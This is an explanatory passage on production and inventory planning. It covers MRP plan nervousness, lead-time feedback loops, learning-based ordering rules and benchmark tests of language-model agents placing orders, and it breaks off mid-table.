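In *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (1986), Blackburn, Kropp and Millen studied this interaction between batch sizes and the planning horizon. They compared five remedies, including freezing part of the schedule, holding safety stock and forecasting beyond the end of the plan. Their comparison covers only nervousness that the planning method itself creates, because they did not test uncertain demand or lead times.

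### Freezing the plan

When a factory freezes the first weeks of its plan, the program can revise only the later ones. In the example, freezing the first two of the four weeks keeps the order for week 3 at 200.

In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) used simulation to test how freezing part of a production plan affects costs. They varied the method of freezing, the length of the frozen period and the length of the whole plan. They found that freezing up to half of the plan had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs.

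This is encouraging for factories with predictable demand. But much of the early research on freezing assumed that planners knew demand in advance, and freezing a plan does little harm if nothing unexpected happens. When demand jumps, the freeze adds to the lead time. If the supplier in the running example froze its production plan for two weeks, its backlog would peak at 266 instead of 166 and cost 3,384 instead of 1,456, even if it learned immediately that demand had risen to 150 units a week.

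A more flexible option is to add a penalty to the objective for every order that the program changes. In the workshop example, any penalty above 50 would keep the batch at 200, while a large jump in demand would still change the plan. The program skips small improvements, or delays them until their combined value exceeds the penalty. The penalty is hard to set because suppliers bear much of the cost of a change, and the factory's accounts don't show that cost.

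### How a longer planned lead time comes true

The examples so far assumed that the lead times in the plan were correct. In a busy factory, however, an order spends much of its time waiting behind other orders, and the plan helps determine how long that queue is. Little's law describes the relationship between averages in a stable system:

work in progress = throughput × lead time

Suppose a workshop finishes 100 units a week and each order takes 4 weeks, so 400 units are in progress. Some orders run late, and the planner raises the planned lead time from 4 to 6 weeks. The program now starts orders 6 weeks before their due date, so it immediately releases two extra weeks of work, and work in progress rises to 600 units. The workshop still finishes only 100 units a week, so a new order takes 6 weeks.

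The measured lead time now matches the plan, so the planner's decision looks correct. But orders can run late as often as before, because each one starts two weeks earlier and takes two weeks longer. If the planner then enters 8 weeks, the lead time will rise to 8 weeks.

Engineers have known about this loop since 1970 and call it the lead time syndrome, according to *Dynamic Planned Lead Times in Production Planning and Control Systems* (Thürer, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022). The model of supply is wrong here, as it was for the shop that kept raising its orders during a shortage.

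The workshop in this example has no spare capacity. If it could make 110 units a week while customers still wanted 100, it would clear the extra 200 units in about 20 weeks. After that, it would finish orders about two weeks early, and the stock of finished goods would protect customers from delays. This may help explain why longer planned lead times improved service in two older studies that Thürer and colleagues cite. With spare capacity, the loop continues only if the planner measures again before the queue has cleared, finds that orders are still slow and raises the lead time further.

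How often planners update the lead time therefore matters. Selçuk, Fransoo and de Kok (2006), in *The effect of updating lead times on the performance of hierarchical planning*, simulated a factory with one shop for components and another for final products. The planning system regularly measured recent lead times and used them to plan new orders. Under certain conditions, frequent updates made lead times erratic and very long.

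### When updates make lead times too short

Thürer and colleagues suspected that the upward spiral would be limited in factories that start work only after a customer has ordered. Such a factory can't have more work in progress than its customers have requested. A factory that produces for stock has no such limit, because it can always start making goods for expected demand.

They simulated a factory with six workstations in a row, eight products and a bottleneck that was busy about 90% of the time. Customers wanted delivery 40 to 50 time units after ordering, and new demand arrived every 10 time units. In the baseline, the planned lead time was always 6 at the bottleneck and 4 at each of the other stations. In the other runs, the program updated each station's lead time with this formula:

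new planned lead time = α × latest measured lead time + (1 − α) × previous planned lead time

If the planned lead time is 4 and orders have recently taken 6, an α of 0.5 gives a new value of 5, and an α of 0.1 gives 4.2. The table shows some results for MRP when customers allowed 45 time units. Each row averages 100 simulation runs.

| Planned lead times | Orders on time | Work in progress | Finished stock |
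|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 69% | 67 | 6.1 |
| Updated every 10 time units, α = 0.5 | 52% | 88 | 4.4 |
| Updated every 30 time units, α = 0.1 | 69% | 74 | 6.7 |
| Updated every 10 time units, α = 0.5, with a lower limit | 77% | 78 | 7.9 |

Updating lead times every 10 time units lowered the share of orders that were on time to between 48% and 58%, depending on α and the delivery date. Rare, cautious updates did no better than keeping lead times constant.

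Most of the damage came from lead times that were too short. When demand is low, queues shrink and orders pass through quickly, so the program lowers the planned lead time and starts new orders later. Machines then stand idle even though customers have already placed orders. When demand picks up, the factory has to make the postponed products along with the new ones, and it can't recover the idle hours.

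To test this explanation, Thürer and colleagues stopped the planned lead times from falling below the constant values of 6 and 4. Between 76% and 80% of orders were then on time, a higher share than with constant lead times.

It isn't clear that updating caused this improvement. The lower limit kept planned lead times from falling below the constant ones, so the factory started many orders earlier. Longer constant lead times might have worked just as well, but Thürer and colleagues tried only one set, which added up to 26 time units, although customers allowed at least 40. The study also covers only production to order, so the claim that the upward spiral is worse in production for stock rests on their reasoning and on earlier work, such as that of Selçuk and colleagues.

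### Limiting the work in progress

A factory can break the upward spiral by capping work in progress. With a cap of 400 units and output of 100 a week, orders take 4 weeks on the shop floor whatever lead time the planner enters. The 200 extra units in the earlier example would remain orders on paper. Customers would not receive the units any sooner, but the factory could still change or cancel the orders without wasting material.

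In return, the factory can't start work early when it has time to spare. A cap can also leave a machine idle if the orders it could process are held back while the work already on the shop floor is queuing at other machines. Thürer and colleagues question caps in factories that use MRP because avoiding idle machines appeared to matter more than limiting work. But they infer this from the success of their lower limit and did not simulate a cap.

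### Putting the queue into the plan

A program can calculate lead times from the work it plans to release, instead of correcting them afterwards. To do this, it needs a clearing function, which estimates how much work a machine will finish in a period given how much is waiting. In the simplest version, the machine finishes everything that is waiting, up to its capacity.

Suppose a machine can do 1,440 minutes of work a day, and orders needing 2,000 minutes are due on Friday evening. Ordinary MRP with a planned lead time of one day would release everything on Friday morning, so 560 minutes of work would be late. A program with a clearing function would release some of the orders on Thursday.

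Seiringer, Altendorfer and Uzsoy (2025), in *Release Date Optimization Using Clearing Functions in MRP*, tested this approach in simulation. They replaced only MRP's calculation of start dates and kept its stock calculations and batch rules. Their simpler factory made four products on three machines. Finished goods cost 2 per unit to hold and late ones cost 38, which gives a critical fractile of 0.95. For each method, they reported the lowest cost across the batch sizes, safety stocks and other settings they tried.

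In some runs, customers changed their forecasts ten days before delivery and again on the last day. At 80% machine use, with large early changes and small late ones, the new method cost 259, compared with 354 for MRP. It also raised the service level from 77% to 92%.

The new method's advantage over MRP almost disappeared when late changes were large. At 85% machine use, the new method cost 286 and MRP cost 333 when both changes were modest. When both were large, the costs were 554 and 563, and the new method's service level was only 80%, compared with 93% for MRP. A better model of the queue helps a factory use its capacity, but it can't predict changes customers make the day before delivery.

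The method has other limits. When capacity is tight, it releases orders earlier, so the factory commits material sooner and has less freedom to change its plans. Planning also remained unstable in a larger simulated factory with 32 products and 16 machines. In preliminary tests there, both methods produced unstable plans when customers' forecasts covered too short a period, so Seiringer and colleagues extended the forecasts from 10 days to 21. Many real customers could not provide reliable forecasts that far ahead.

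*Lead time anticipation in supply chain operations planning* describes a related method that first makes a plan ignoring capacity, then adjusts the releases to smooth the workload. This keeps the main planning model simple because it doesn't have to include the relationship between queues and lead times, which is nonlinear and hard to express in the usual linear equations.

### Breakdowns, rush orders and learned schedules

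Machine failures and rush orders can make a schedule outdated within hours. Learned scheduling tries to handle these disruptions by training a program on many simulated days, including disrupted ones, to choose which job each machine should do next. A natural benchmark for such a program is a fixed rule such as "earliest due date first", which Seiringer and colleagues used to sequence orders in their simulated factory.

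Even a perfect scheduler can't restore lost capacity. If the workshop, which can make 110 units a week and has weekly demand for 100, stops for a week, it falls 100 units behind and needs about ten weeks to catch up. A rush order for 55 units delays everything behind it by half a week. Immediate replanning helps the workshop choose which orders should wait, which is useful when some customers can accept a delay. But if the program also treats the breakdown as evidence of permanently longer lead times, it will release more work into a queue that is already too long.

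Machine learning can also predict the lead times themselves. Seiringer and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Schneckenreither, Haeussler and Gerhold in which a neural network forecasts how long orders will take, and the program uses the forecast to decide when to start them. The network can respond to a growing queue before any late order appears in the records.

However, an accurate forecast does not necessarily break the loop. In the fully loaded workshop, a network that predicts a lead time of 6 weeks for a queue of 600 units is correct, but the program would keep the queue at 600 by starting orders 6 weeks ahead. To shorten the queue, the program has to account for how the lead time would change if it released less work.

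The 2021 model sets a maximum for planned lead times, which guards against the upward spiral. Thürer and colleagues recommend setting a minimum in factories that produce to order. A planner who chose the wrong limit could therefore leave the problem unsolved, however good the neural network's forecasts were.

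## Can a system that keeps learning keep up?

The shop's program in the running example already learns in a limited way, because every week it puts a new average of recent sales into the same ordering formula. A program can also look for signs that demand has shifted and discard the data from before the shift. More advanced systems replace the formula with a decision rule trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error and gives a numerical reward for good outcomes.

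All of these methods change the forecast or the ordering rule but leave the objective as someone wrote it. They can therefore correct a wrong model of demand or supply, but not a shortage cost that is too low.

### Deciding that demand has shifted

Suppose the program forecasts from all past sales until it finds evidence of a change. Every four weeks, it compares average sales over the latest four weeks with the long-run average of 100. If demand is steady, the four-week average has a standard deviation of 10. If that average is below 80 or above 120, the program restarts and forecasts from those four weeks alone.

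Chance sets off this alarm in about 4.6% of checks, or roughly six times in ten years for each product. After a false alarm, the program discards the shop's older data and keeps only the four misleading weeks that triggered it. When the false alarm is caused by unusually high weeks, they average about 124, and the target jumps from 434 to about 529.

Widening the limits to 70 and 130 reduces false alarms to about one every 28 years. But the program then takes an average of 25 weeks to detect a real rise to 120, compared with 8 weeks under the narrower limits.

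### How much does it cost not to know?

*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* studies how well any program can manage this trade-off. It considers one product with a fixed lead time, known holding and shortage costs, and an order-up-to target that the program may change every period. The distribution of demand changes abruptly several times and stays the same between changes. The program has no information about the timing or number of these changes.

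The paper measures performance by dynamic regret, which adds up, over all periods, the difference between the long-run average cost of the target in use and that of the best target for current demand. In the running example, a target of 400 costs about 80 a week and the best target costs 56, so a shop that stays at 400 adds about 24 to its regret every week.

This measure leaves out some of the damage from a change. If demand rises to 150 and the shop moves its target to 634, its regret is zero from then on, even though customers still wait weeks for the first larger delivery.

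The main result applies when customers wait for missing goods:

regret grows no faster than σ × (L + 1) × √(S × T)

Here σ measures the spread of demand, L is the lead time (3 in the running example, because this formula doesn't count the week the stock must then last), S is the number of stretches and T is the number of periods. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. If the shop runs four times as long with the same S, the limit on its total regret doubles, so the limit on its average weekly regret halves. If there are four times as many stretches in the same number of weeks, both limits double.

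The paper also proves that no program can guarantee slower growth than √(S × T), even if it is given the number of changes in advance. Watching for changes therefore doesn't worsen the growth rate when demand stays steady.

However, a shop can't work out how much it will lose from a growth rate alone. The algorithm compares targets using a margin of error that has to hold in the worst case. For the shop in the running example, after ten years of weekly sales, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 350 a week at 95% confidence, which is six times the shop's usual cost. The true error would normally be much smaller, but an algorithm that applied this margin literally would take many years to choose between targets.

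The simulations are more informative. They cover 10,000 periods, or about 27 years of daily orders, and being one unit short costs 49 times as much as holding one unit. The table shows results for a lead time of two periods when customers wait for out-of-stock items. Extra cost is the regret divided by the cost of always using the best target.

| Method | Extra cost if demand never changes | Extra cost with about 20 stretches |
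|---|---|---|
| Restarts on the exact dates of the changes | 5% | 30% |
| Restarts at regular intervals | 5% | 249% |
| Detects the changes itself | 6% | 200% |

Detection beat regular restarts, but the shop still paid about three times as much as it would have with the best targets, probably partly because the algorithm clears its data after each detected change and starts again from the highest target on its list. The paper describes its algorithms as comparatively close to the method that has the exact dates, especially when changes are frequent, but with 20 stretches the gap between 30% and 200% is still large. The two methods did equally badly, at about 140%, when there was no lead time and demand changed roughly every 20 periods.

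These simulations compared learning algorithms only with other learning algorithms. They didn't test a simple forecast from recent sales with a safety stock, so the results don't show whether a firm that plans this way would gain by switching.

### Why lead times make learning harder

The shop ordered this week's delivery three weeks ago, so this week's costs partly reflect a decision made then. Suppose the program raises the target from 434 to 460 units to test whether a larger reserve costs less. The 26 extra units take three weeks to arrive. If demand rises in the meantime, the shelf may be empty despite the higher target, and the experiment will look like a failure.

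The program has to keep a target for many weeks to measure its cost, but it also has to keep checking other targets to notice a change in demand quickly. It can do both when customers wait for stock, because it then has a complete record of demand and can calculate what any other target would have cost.

When customers leave instead of waiting for stock, sales records don't show how much more they would have bought. A program that used a stock target of 434 units can work out what would have happened with a target of 400, but not with 500. The results of higher targets are what it most needs to know after demand rises.

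If goods arrive immediately, the program can fill this gap by occasionally stocking as much as it might ever need. These tests cost money, but regret still grows in line with √(S × T). With a lead time, the shop can't recover quickly from a test, because it first has to sell the surplus and the goods already on the way. The program can't use data from those weeks to estimate costs, and has to start measuring again afterward.

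*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* avoids these tests by using the shape of the cost curve, which falls toward the best target and rises beyond it. If the best target has moved above the range the program can evaluate, the curve must also have changed somewhere within that range. That change may be slight, so detecting it takes more data.

The guarantee is weaker as a result. For a fixed number of changes, halving the limit on average regret takes about eight times as long, rather than four times. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid this. In its simulations, the algorithms did about as well when unmet demand was lost as when customers waited, so the practical difficulty may be smaller than the theory suggests.

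### Which old forecast errors still count?

A program also has to decide how much old data to use when it sets safety stock. Safety stock depends on the size of forecast errors, which shrink as forecasters improve. If the errors in the running example shrank by half, the shop would need 17 units of safety stock instead of 34, and a program that still used the old errors would hold twice as much as necessary.

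Fernández-Palacios and colleagues found signs that forecasts improved over time at the consumer goods company they studied. From 2021 to 2024, forecast errors became less biased or less spread out for about 90% of products, and both for 61%. The improvement was uneven, with temporary setbacks when, for example, the company changed its promotions.

Their method, LOWDII, removes each product's past errors one at a time and measures how far each removal shifts the distribution. It permanently discards an error if removing it causes an exceptionally large shift compared with removing the product's other errors. They present this as an alternative to judging errors by their age or size.

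For a list of n errors, the shift equals the average distance between one error and all the others, divided by n. An error farther from the middle therefore never scores lower than a closer one on the same side. LOWDII is in effect an outlier filter with a generous limit, and it doesn't account for when the errors occurred.

They tested LOWDII by simulating 2025 for 153 products, with safety stocks based on errors from the previous four years. It met the company's target of delivering 98% of the units requested. It needed 19% less stock than a method that kept all four years of errors, and 5.1% less than a standard outlier filter. Two methods that gave more weight to recent errors also needed more stock than LOWDII.

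The company's existing rule, which used only the most recent year, did just as well. Average stock differed by 0.2%, and none of the four measures of stock and service differed significantly. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues argue that one year of data is too little to rely on, which is statistically fair, but in this test the company would have gained almost nothing by switching. The test also provides little evidence about shocks, because they excluded 2020 from the data and gave the simulated factory enough capacity each week to match that week's real sales.

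### Training an ordering rule on past sales

In reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in recent sales, prices, costs, stock on hand and goods on order, and returns an order quantity without needing a separate forecast or a formula for safety stock. Madeka and colleagues at Amazon developed an influential version of this approach in 2022. According to Maggiar and colleagues, also at Amazon, it can handle lost sales and random lead times and succeeded in experiments at the company, but they don't say how large the gains were.

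The training replays old sales records:

1. The simulator gives the network a starting stock and the sales history up to that date.
2. The network chooses an order, and the simulator delivers it after the lead time.
3. The simulator subtracts each week's recorded demand and adds up the profit, including the costs of shortages and leftover stock.
4. The computer calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would have changed the total profit, and it adjusts the weights accordingly.

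Suppose the network orders 100 units, and in the week they arrive, 20 customers find the shelf empty. One more unit would have saved the shop 4, so the computer adjusts the network's weights to make it order more in similar situations. It repeats this thousands of times, usually for many products at once.

One record of demand can be used to test any number of ordering rules without risk to real customers, but only if customers would have wanted the same goods whatever the shop had ordered.

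Maggiar and colleagues compared such a network with the conventional "predict, then optimize" method. They used about 33,000 weekly sales histories from 54 shops of Corporación Favorita, a retailer in Ecuador, and added artificial prices and costs. Both systems trained on the first 84 weeks. Over the next 85 weeks, the network earned 0.62% more than the conventional method. Over all 156 weeks after training, which included a major earthquake in April 2016, it earned 0.85% more.

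The network did better mainly by holding less stock, especially around Christmas. The conventional method was a fairly weak benchmark because it planned only one period ahead and did not account for the cost of stock left over after the peak. Goods also arrived immediately in the simulation, so the comparison does not show how the network would perform with lead times. Maggiar and colleagues did not report a field test.

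The network also stopped learning after training. It could respond to a rise in sales because recent sales were among its inputs, but it turned sales into orders the same way for three years.

### A field test at JD.com

The best evidence from real shops or warehouses comes from *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The study's system learns in two main stages, so that it starts from sensible orders instead of random ones.

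For each product category, a simulator replays past demand with different stock levels, each set as a number of days of sales to cover. An optimisation program then picks the combination of levels that ties up the least money in stock while keeping lost sales below a limit. The neural network first learns to forecast sales and then to imitate these choices.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the network tries other orders. Part of its reward depends on how close its order is to the reference order, which comes from the optimisation program or from human experts. The rest depends on a simulation, where the network gains a point if its order improves both stock turnover and lost sales, and loses one if it makes both worse. A further penalty discourages it from moving too far from what it learned by imitation.

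JD.com tested the system from 1 September to 1 October 2025 on 331 snack products, across 3,899 combinations of product and distribution centre. Compared with the company's existing algorithm, holding costs fell by about 30%, stock turned over 5.27 days faster, and the in-stock rate rose by 2.29%. Zhao and colleagues also compared changes over time in the two groups to separate the system's effect from general trends that month.

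These gains are far larger than those in the Ecuadorian simulation, and encouragingly, shortages did not increase when stock fell. But the test lasted one month and covered one kind of product, and several of the researchers work for JD.com. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. There was also no major shock that month, so it is unclear how the system would cope with one.

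### When the network leaves familiar territory

Maggiar and colleagues used the earthquake in the Ecuadorian data to see what happens after a shock. In a separate experiment with a lead time of five weeks, they trained networks on 26 weeks of sales from 2013, which included neither Christmas nor the earthquake, and tested them on sales from 2014 to 2017.

Many of the networks coped well, placing large orders after each surge and then returning to normal. But some trained on small samples of products failed completely. After the earthquake, one kept buying more and more even though its stock was already far too high.

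During training, stock of one typical product had usually stayed between 0 and about 300 units. The network ordered sensibly within that range, but its orders above it were essentially random because it hadn't learned what to do there. A surge in sales led to a large order, which pushed stock above the familiar range, where the network could order still more. An order-up-to rule can't fail this way, since it orders nothing when the inventory position is above the target.

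Maggiar and colleagues therefore added a training penalty based on what earlier theory had proved about good ordering rules. An extra unit in stock should never increase the order, and it should not reduce the order by more than one unit. The penalty applies when the network violates either condition. It changes how the network trains but leaves the company's costs in the objective the same.

They trained 200 pairs of networks, each pair on a different sample of 1,000 products, with the penalty applied to one network in each pair. The typical network earned about 2,200 per period with or without the penalty. But a few of the networks without it did so badly that the average for that group was a loss of about 735,000. The networks with the penalty avoided these collapses. When the training sample had 10,000 products, the average without the penalty was also close to normal, at 2,232.

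A firm that judged these networks by their typical result would have missed the danger. The penalty also protects only against absurd orders, and provides no information about whether higher demand after an earthquake will last a week or a year.

### Training on sales that the system itself limited

Replaying old sales is less reliable when the shelf was often empty. Suppose customers wanted 150 units a week but an earlier program stocked only 100, so recorded sales were 100. In the simulator, a network that stocks 150 appears to have 50 units left over every week, so it learns to order as little as the old program did. Maggiar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Ecuadorian records are censored in this way, although they treat recorded sales as demand.

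Repeated retraining can make the error grow. For example, a bakery throws away unsold loaves each evening. Daily demand averages 100 loaves with a standard deviation of 20, a leftover loaf costs 1, and a missed sale costs 4, so the best stock is about 117 loaves. Once a year, the bakery's program recalculates the average and standard deviation from recorded sales.

Whenever the bakery sells out, the program records 117 sales, however many people wanted bread. Its estimate of average demand drops to about 98 and the standard deviation to about 17, so it cuts the stock to 112. The next year, sales can't exceed 112, and the program cuts the stock to 109. Eventually the stock settles at around 106. The bakery then sells out on 37% of days instead of 20%, and its costs are about 15% higher. The stock stops falling because the bakery still has bread left on most days, and on those days recorded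 sales match demand.

### How re-estimation can spiral down

The decline can go much further when the system's decisions change what customers buy. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed this in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. Airlines reserve some seats for passengers who will pay full fare, and may use past full-fare sales to estimate how many to reserve. These estimates go wrong if the airlines assume that the number of cheap seats available doesn't affect full-fare demand.

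Suppose a plane has 100 seats and each flight attracts 90 passengers, who would all pay 400 but will buy a ticket for 200 if one is left. The airline starts by reserving 60 seats for full fare. For each later flight, it reserves as many seats as it sold at full fare on the previous one.

| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 28,000 |
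| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 24,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 18,000 |

After every flight, the data seem to show that the airline reserved ten too many seats for full-fare passengers. It sells those seats at the cheap fare for the next flight, ten more passengers pay 200 instead of 400, and the new data seem to support reserving even fewer. If the airline had sold no cheap tickets, it would have earned 36,000 on every flight.

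Averaging more data only slows the decline. With the average of the last five flights, the airline still gives up about three protected seats per flight. Correcting for censored demand wouldn't help either, because the protected seats never sell out in this example. The airline's model of demand is wrong, but its own decisions keep producing data that fit the model. To stop the decline, the airline would have to estimate how passengers choose between fares, or sometimes offer fewer cheap seats than its model recommends and observe the results.

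The example is extreme because every passenger is willing to pay full fare. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt give more general conditions under which protected seats, full-fare sales and revenue all fall over time. A shop could face a similar problem if it stocked premium and budget versions of a product and estimated demand for each from its own sales.

### Learning from phantom orders

A supplier's decisions can also inflate the demand it records. In the earlier example of duplicate orders, 200 new customers a week looked like 300 because both distributors were out of stock. A program that forecasts from the last five weeks would predict 300 after five weeks of shortage. A program that adapts faster would make the same mistake sooner.

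Shift detection could make this worse. The rise from 200 to 300 is a real change in the order data, so a good detector should find it. The program would then discard the data from before the shortage, which is its best evidence of what customers need. When supply recovers and the duplicate orders disappear, it would have to detect a second change and start again.

Reinforcement learning on replayed orders has a different weakness. The replay would contain 300 orders a week however much stock the simulated supplier held, although customers would not have ordered twice if the goods had been available. The network would therefore learn to prepare for duplicate orders that its larger stock would have prevented. The experiments at Amazon and JD.com don't test this, because both systems order for retailers and learn from shoppers' purchases. Retraining more often would not remove the duplicates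 from a supplier's data.

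## Do language-model agents adapt better than fixed rules?

The learning systems described so far work from numbers such as sales, prices and stock. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can also use a product description and a date. It can raise a forecast for swimwear in spring even if the shop has never sold swimwear. A language-model agent uses such a model to read the state of the system and place orders itself. It needs no training on the shop's data, which could help when a change in demand has made the old data misleading.

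### Four ways to combine a formula with a model

Baek and colleagues' benchmark, InventoryBench, contains 1,320 simulated ordering problems, each covering one product for 47 or 50 weeks. Of these, 720 use artificial demand and 600 use the 2019 sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Each problem starts with no stock and only five weeks of past demand. Orders arrive immediately, after four weeks, or unreliably, with some never arriving. Customers leave if the product is out of stock, but the program still receives the full demand figure, so the benchmark doesn't test censored demand.

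Baek and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Formula alone:** the order-up-to rule described earlier chooses every order.
- **Model alone:** the language model chooses every order.
- **Model overrides formula:** the model receives the formula's recommendation and a description of its assumptions, then chooses the order.
- **Model feeds formula:** the model estimates the lead time and future demand, and the formula calculates the order from these estimates.

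The model starts fresh each week, but it can leave itself short notes about lasting changes, such as a longer lead time. The table gives the scores with Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, again as shares of the ideal profit.

| | Formula alone | Model alone | Model overrides formula | Model feeds formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Steady demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
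| Sudden lasting rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden lasting fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Several changes | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| Unreliable deliveries | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |

The rows for demand patterns and H&M products cover only problems with reliable deliveries. In those problems, the model was most useful as a forecaster that detected changes in demand, while the formula calculated how much to order. The gain was largest for trends and lasting falls in demand. When demand changed several times, no method that used a model beat the formula alone.

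The formula also performed better than the model when demand was steady, because its assumptions were correct and the model sometimes mistook random variation for a real change. In one problem, demand averaged about 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 25, and in week 9 customers wanted 145. Demand that high should occur by chance in about two of every 50 weeks. Gemini treated the increase as lasting and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Over the following five weeks, customers wanted 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63 units.

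Unreliable deliveries reversed the ranking of the two combined methods. The formula keeps counting a lost order as stock on the way. In the running example, after four lost orders of 100, the inventory position would include 400 units that will never arrive. A target of 434 would then give the shop only 34 real units. For one H&M strap top, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units on the way. Gemini identified several of those orders as lost, estimated the real figure at 390, and ordered 210.

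xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had similar results. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 with all three methods, probably because it tended to ignore the formula's recommendation.

### Orders that hardly respond to costs

A shop should ideally have stock left over in about half of all weeks when the critical fractile is 0.50, and in nearly all weeks when it is 0.95. Gemini on its own had stock left over in 74% of weeks at 0.50 and 76% at 0.95.

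The formula moved further in the right direction, from 47% to 60%. Because of lead times, neither method could match the fractile exactly, so Baek and colleagues looked only at how much each method responded. Between the lowest and highest fractile, the share of weeks with leftover stock rose by about 10 percentage points when the model fed the formula and by 7 points when the model overrode it.

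Gemini's habit lowered its score much more in some shops than in others. With steady demand, a four-week lead time and a fractile of 0.95, it scored 0.842, not far behind the formula's 0.876. With a fractile of 0.50, it scored 0.015, while the formula scored 0.519. At that fractile, storing a unit for one week costs as much as selling one earns, so the cost of storing leftover stock used up nearly all the profit.

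GPT-5 Mini overstocked much less, with goods left over in 54% to 58% of weeks, but it hardly responded to costs either. This fault differs from a wrong objective or a wrong model of demand, because the instructions gave the correct costs and even a perfect forecast would not have shown how much safety stock to add. A manager who raised the shortage cost to get fuller shelves would see little change in the orders.

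### How strong was the formula?

The formula in these tests weights every past week equally, so almost any method that gives more weight to recent sales should beat it on a trend. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical methods could also detect shifts and trends, but argue that each pattern needs its own method, whereas a language model can try to recognise all of them.

On the same 1,320 problems, *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder baseline that gave each product one constant order-up-to target, chosen with hindsight as the best for the whole period. These fixed targets scored 0.589, more than any of the ten methods in the original study, nine of which used a language model every week. No shop could choose its targets this way, but one that happened to set the right targets and never changed them would have earned more than the agents did.

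SabreAgent, developed at JD.com, places orders using forecasts and simulations rather than a language model. It runs several simple forecasting methods and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It then simulates possible demand to estimate how much stock will remain when the order arrives. When lead times are fixed, it adds units to the order until the next one would probably cost more to store than it would earn. When deliveries are unreliable, it estimates how many orders will arrive and tests different targets and order limits in simulation.

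The complete system scored 0.631, and its conventional core alone scored 0.618. The difference came from work that a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did in advance. It used each H&M product description to draw a seasonal curve for the year, which raised scores on those products by 1.8%. It also proposed ordering rules. Liu and colleagues kept the type that did best on separately generated problems, which raised scores under unreliable deliveries by 2.3%.

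SabreAgent's advantage is most convincing with a four-week lead time, where it scored 0.669 on artificial demand, compared with 0.558 for the best earlier method. The result for unreliable deliveries is harder to interpret. One week after placing an order, SabreAgent can work out from the total stock in transit whether the order has been lost, whereas the formula in the original study kept counting lost orders. The benchmark uses only two sequences of delivery times for all 440 problems with unreliable deliveries, one for artificial demand and one for H&M products. Liu and colleagues also knew some details of the benchmark while they were developing the system, so the test wasn't fully independent.

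A model's weekly judgement may still be useful when supply is unreliable. Liu and colleagues let the same model adjust SabreAgent's orders each week on a sample of 124 problems. They found a clear gain only for H&M products with unreliable deliveries.

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) studies a similar division of labour, in which language models write reusable algorithms for inventory and other planning problems. It compares these algorithms with standard rules. A firm can test such an algorithm before using it, and the algorithm can then produce the same order whenever it receives the same inputs.

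### Four agents in the Beer Game

In a supply chain, an agent must also respond to orders from other agents. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues studied this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. Language models played all four roles in the Beer Game, and customer demand rose from four to eight cases a week after the fourth week.

The human baseline came from eleven teams of Georgia Tech students, who played for 20 weeks at an average cost of 3,207. That average excludes a twelfth team, whose cost reached 208,920. Without any help, GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 2,080, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, 728. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o mini, for example, averaged 7,093.

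Qwen's best result, 652, was about 80% below the students' average. For this result, the model had a spending limit and received the current customer demand in every role. The detailed results list the 20-week Qwen games under a different model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it isn't certain which model produced the result.

Four bad games raised the students' average cost a lot. The median team's cost was only 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average. Only one team beat Qwen's 728, so Qwen's advantage doesn't depend on a few poor teams.

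Students are also not professional planners, though Long and colleagues cite research in which the two groups performed similarly in this game. More seriously, the study didn't include an order-up-to rule, so although it shows that some models can beat students, it doesn't show that they can beat a fixed rule. The game may also favour the models, because it is a classic of business teaching and the instructions mention it by name. Their training data probably included advice on how to play it.

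Results can be very different in a broader task. *MerchantBench* had eight language models run a simulated online store for 365 days, using data on nearly 100,000 real products. The models had to manage cash and respond to supplier problems as well as order stock. The best set-up finished with only 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

The InventoryBench and Beer Game results depend on the models tested, which are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 mini did compared with GPT-4o mini, but nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest models in either setting.

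Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with a more specific instruction about backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their detailed results, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. Giving agents the current customer demand lowered costs for all four models they compared. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further but made the newer models do worse than with current demand alone.

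### When identical games end differently

Unlike an order-up-to rule, a language model may order different amounts when demand is the same, because its output is partly random. Long and colleagues therefore ran each set-up 30 times with identical demand in a 25-week version of the game. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the average. The last two rows show Qwen with each of the two remedies Long and colleagues tried, a spending limit and extra training.

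| Agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst run |
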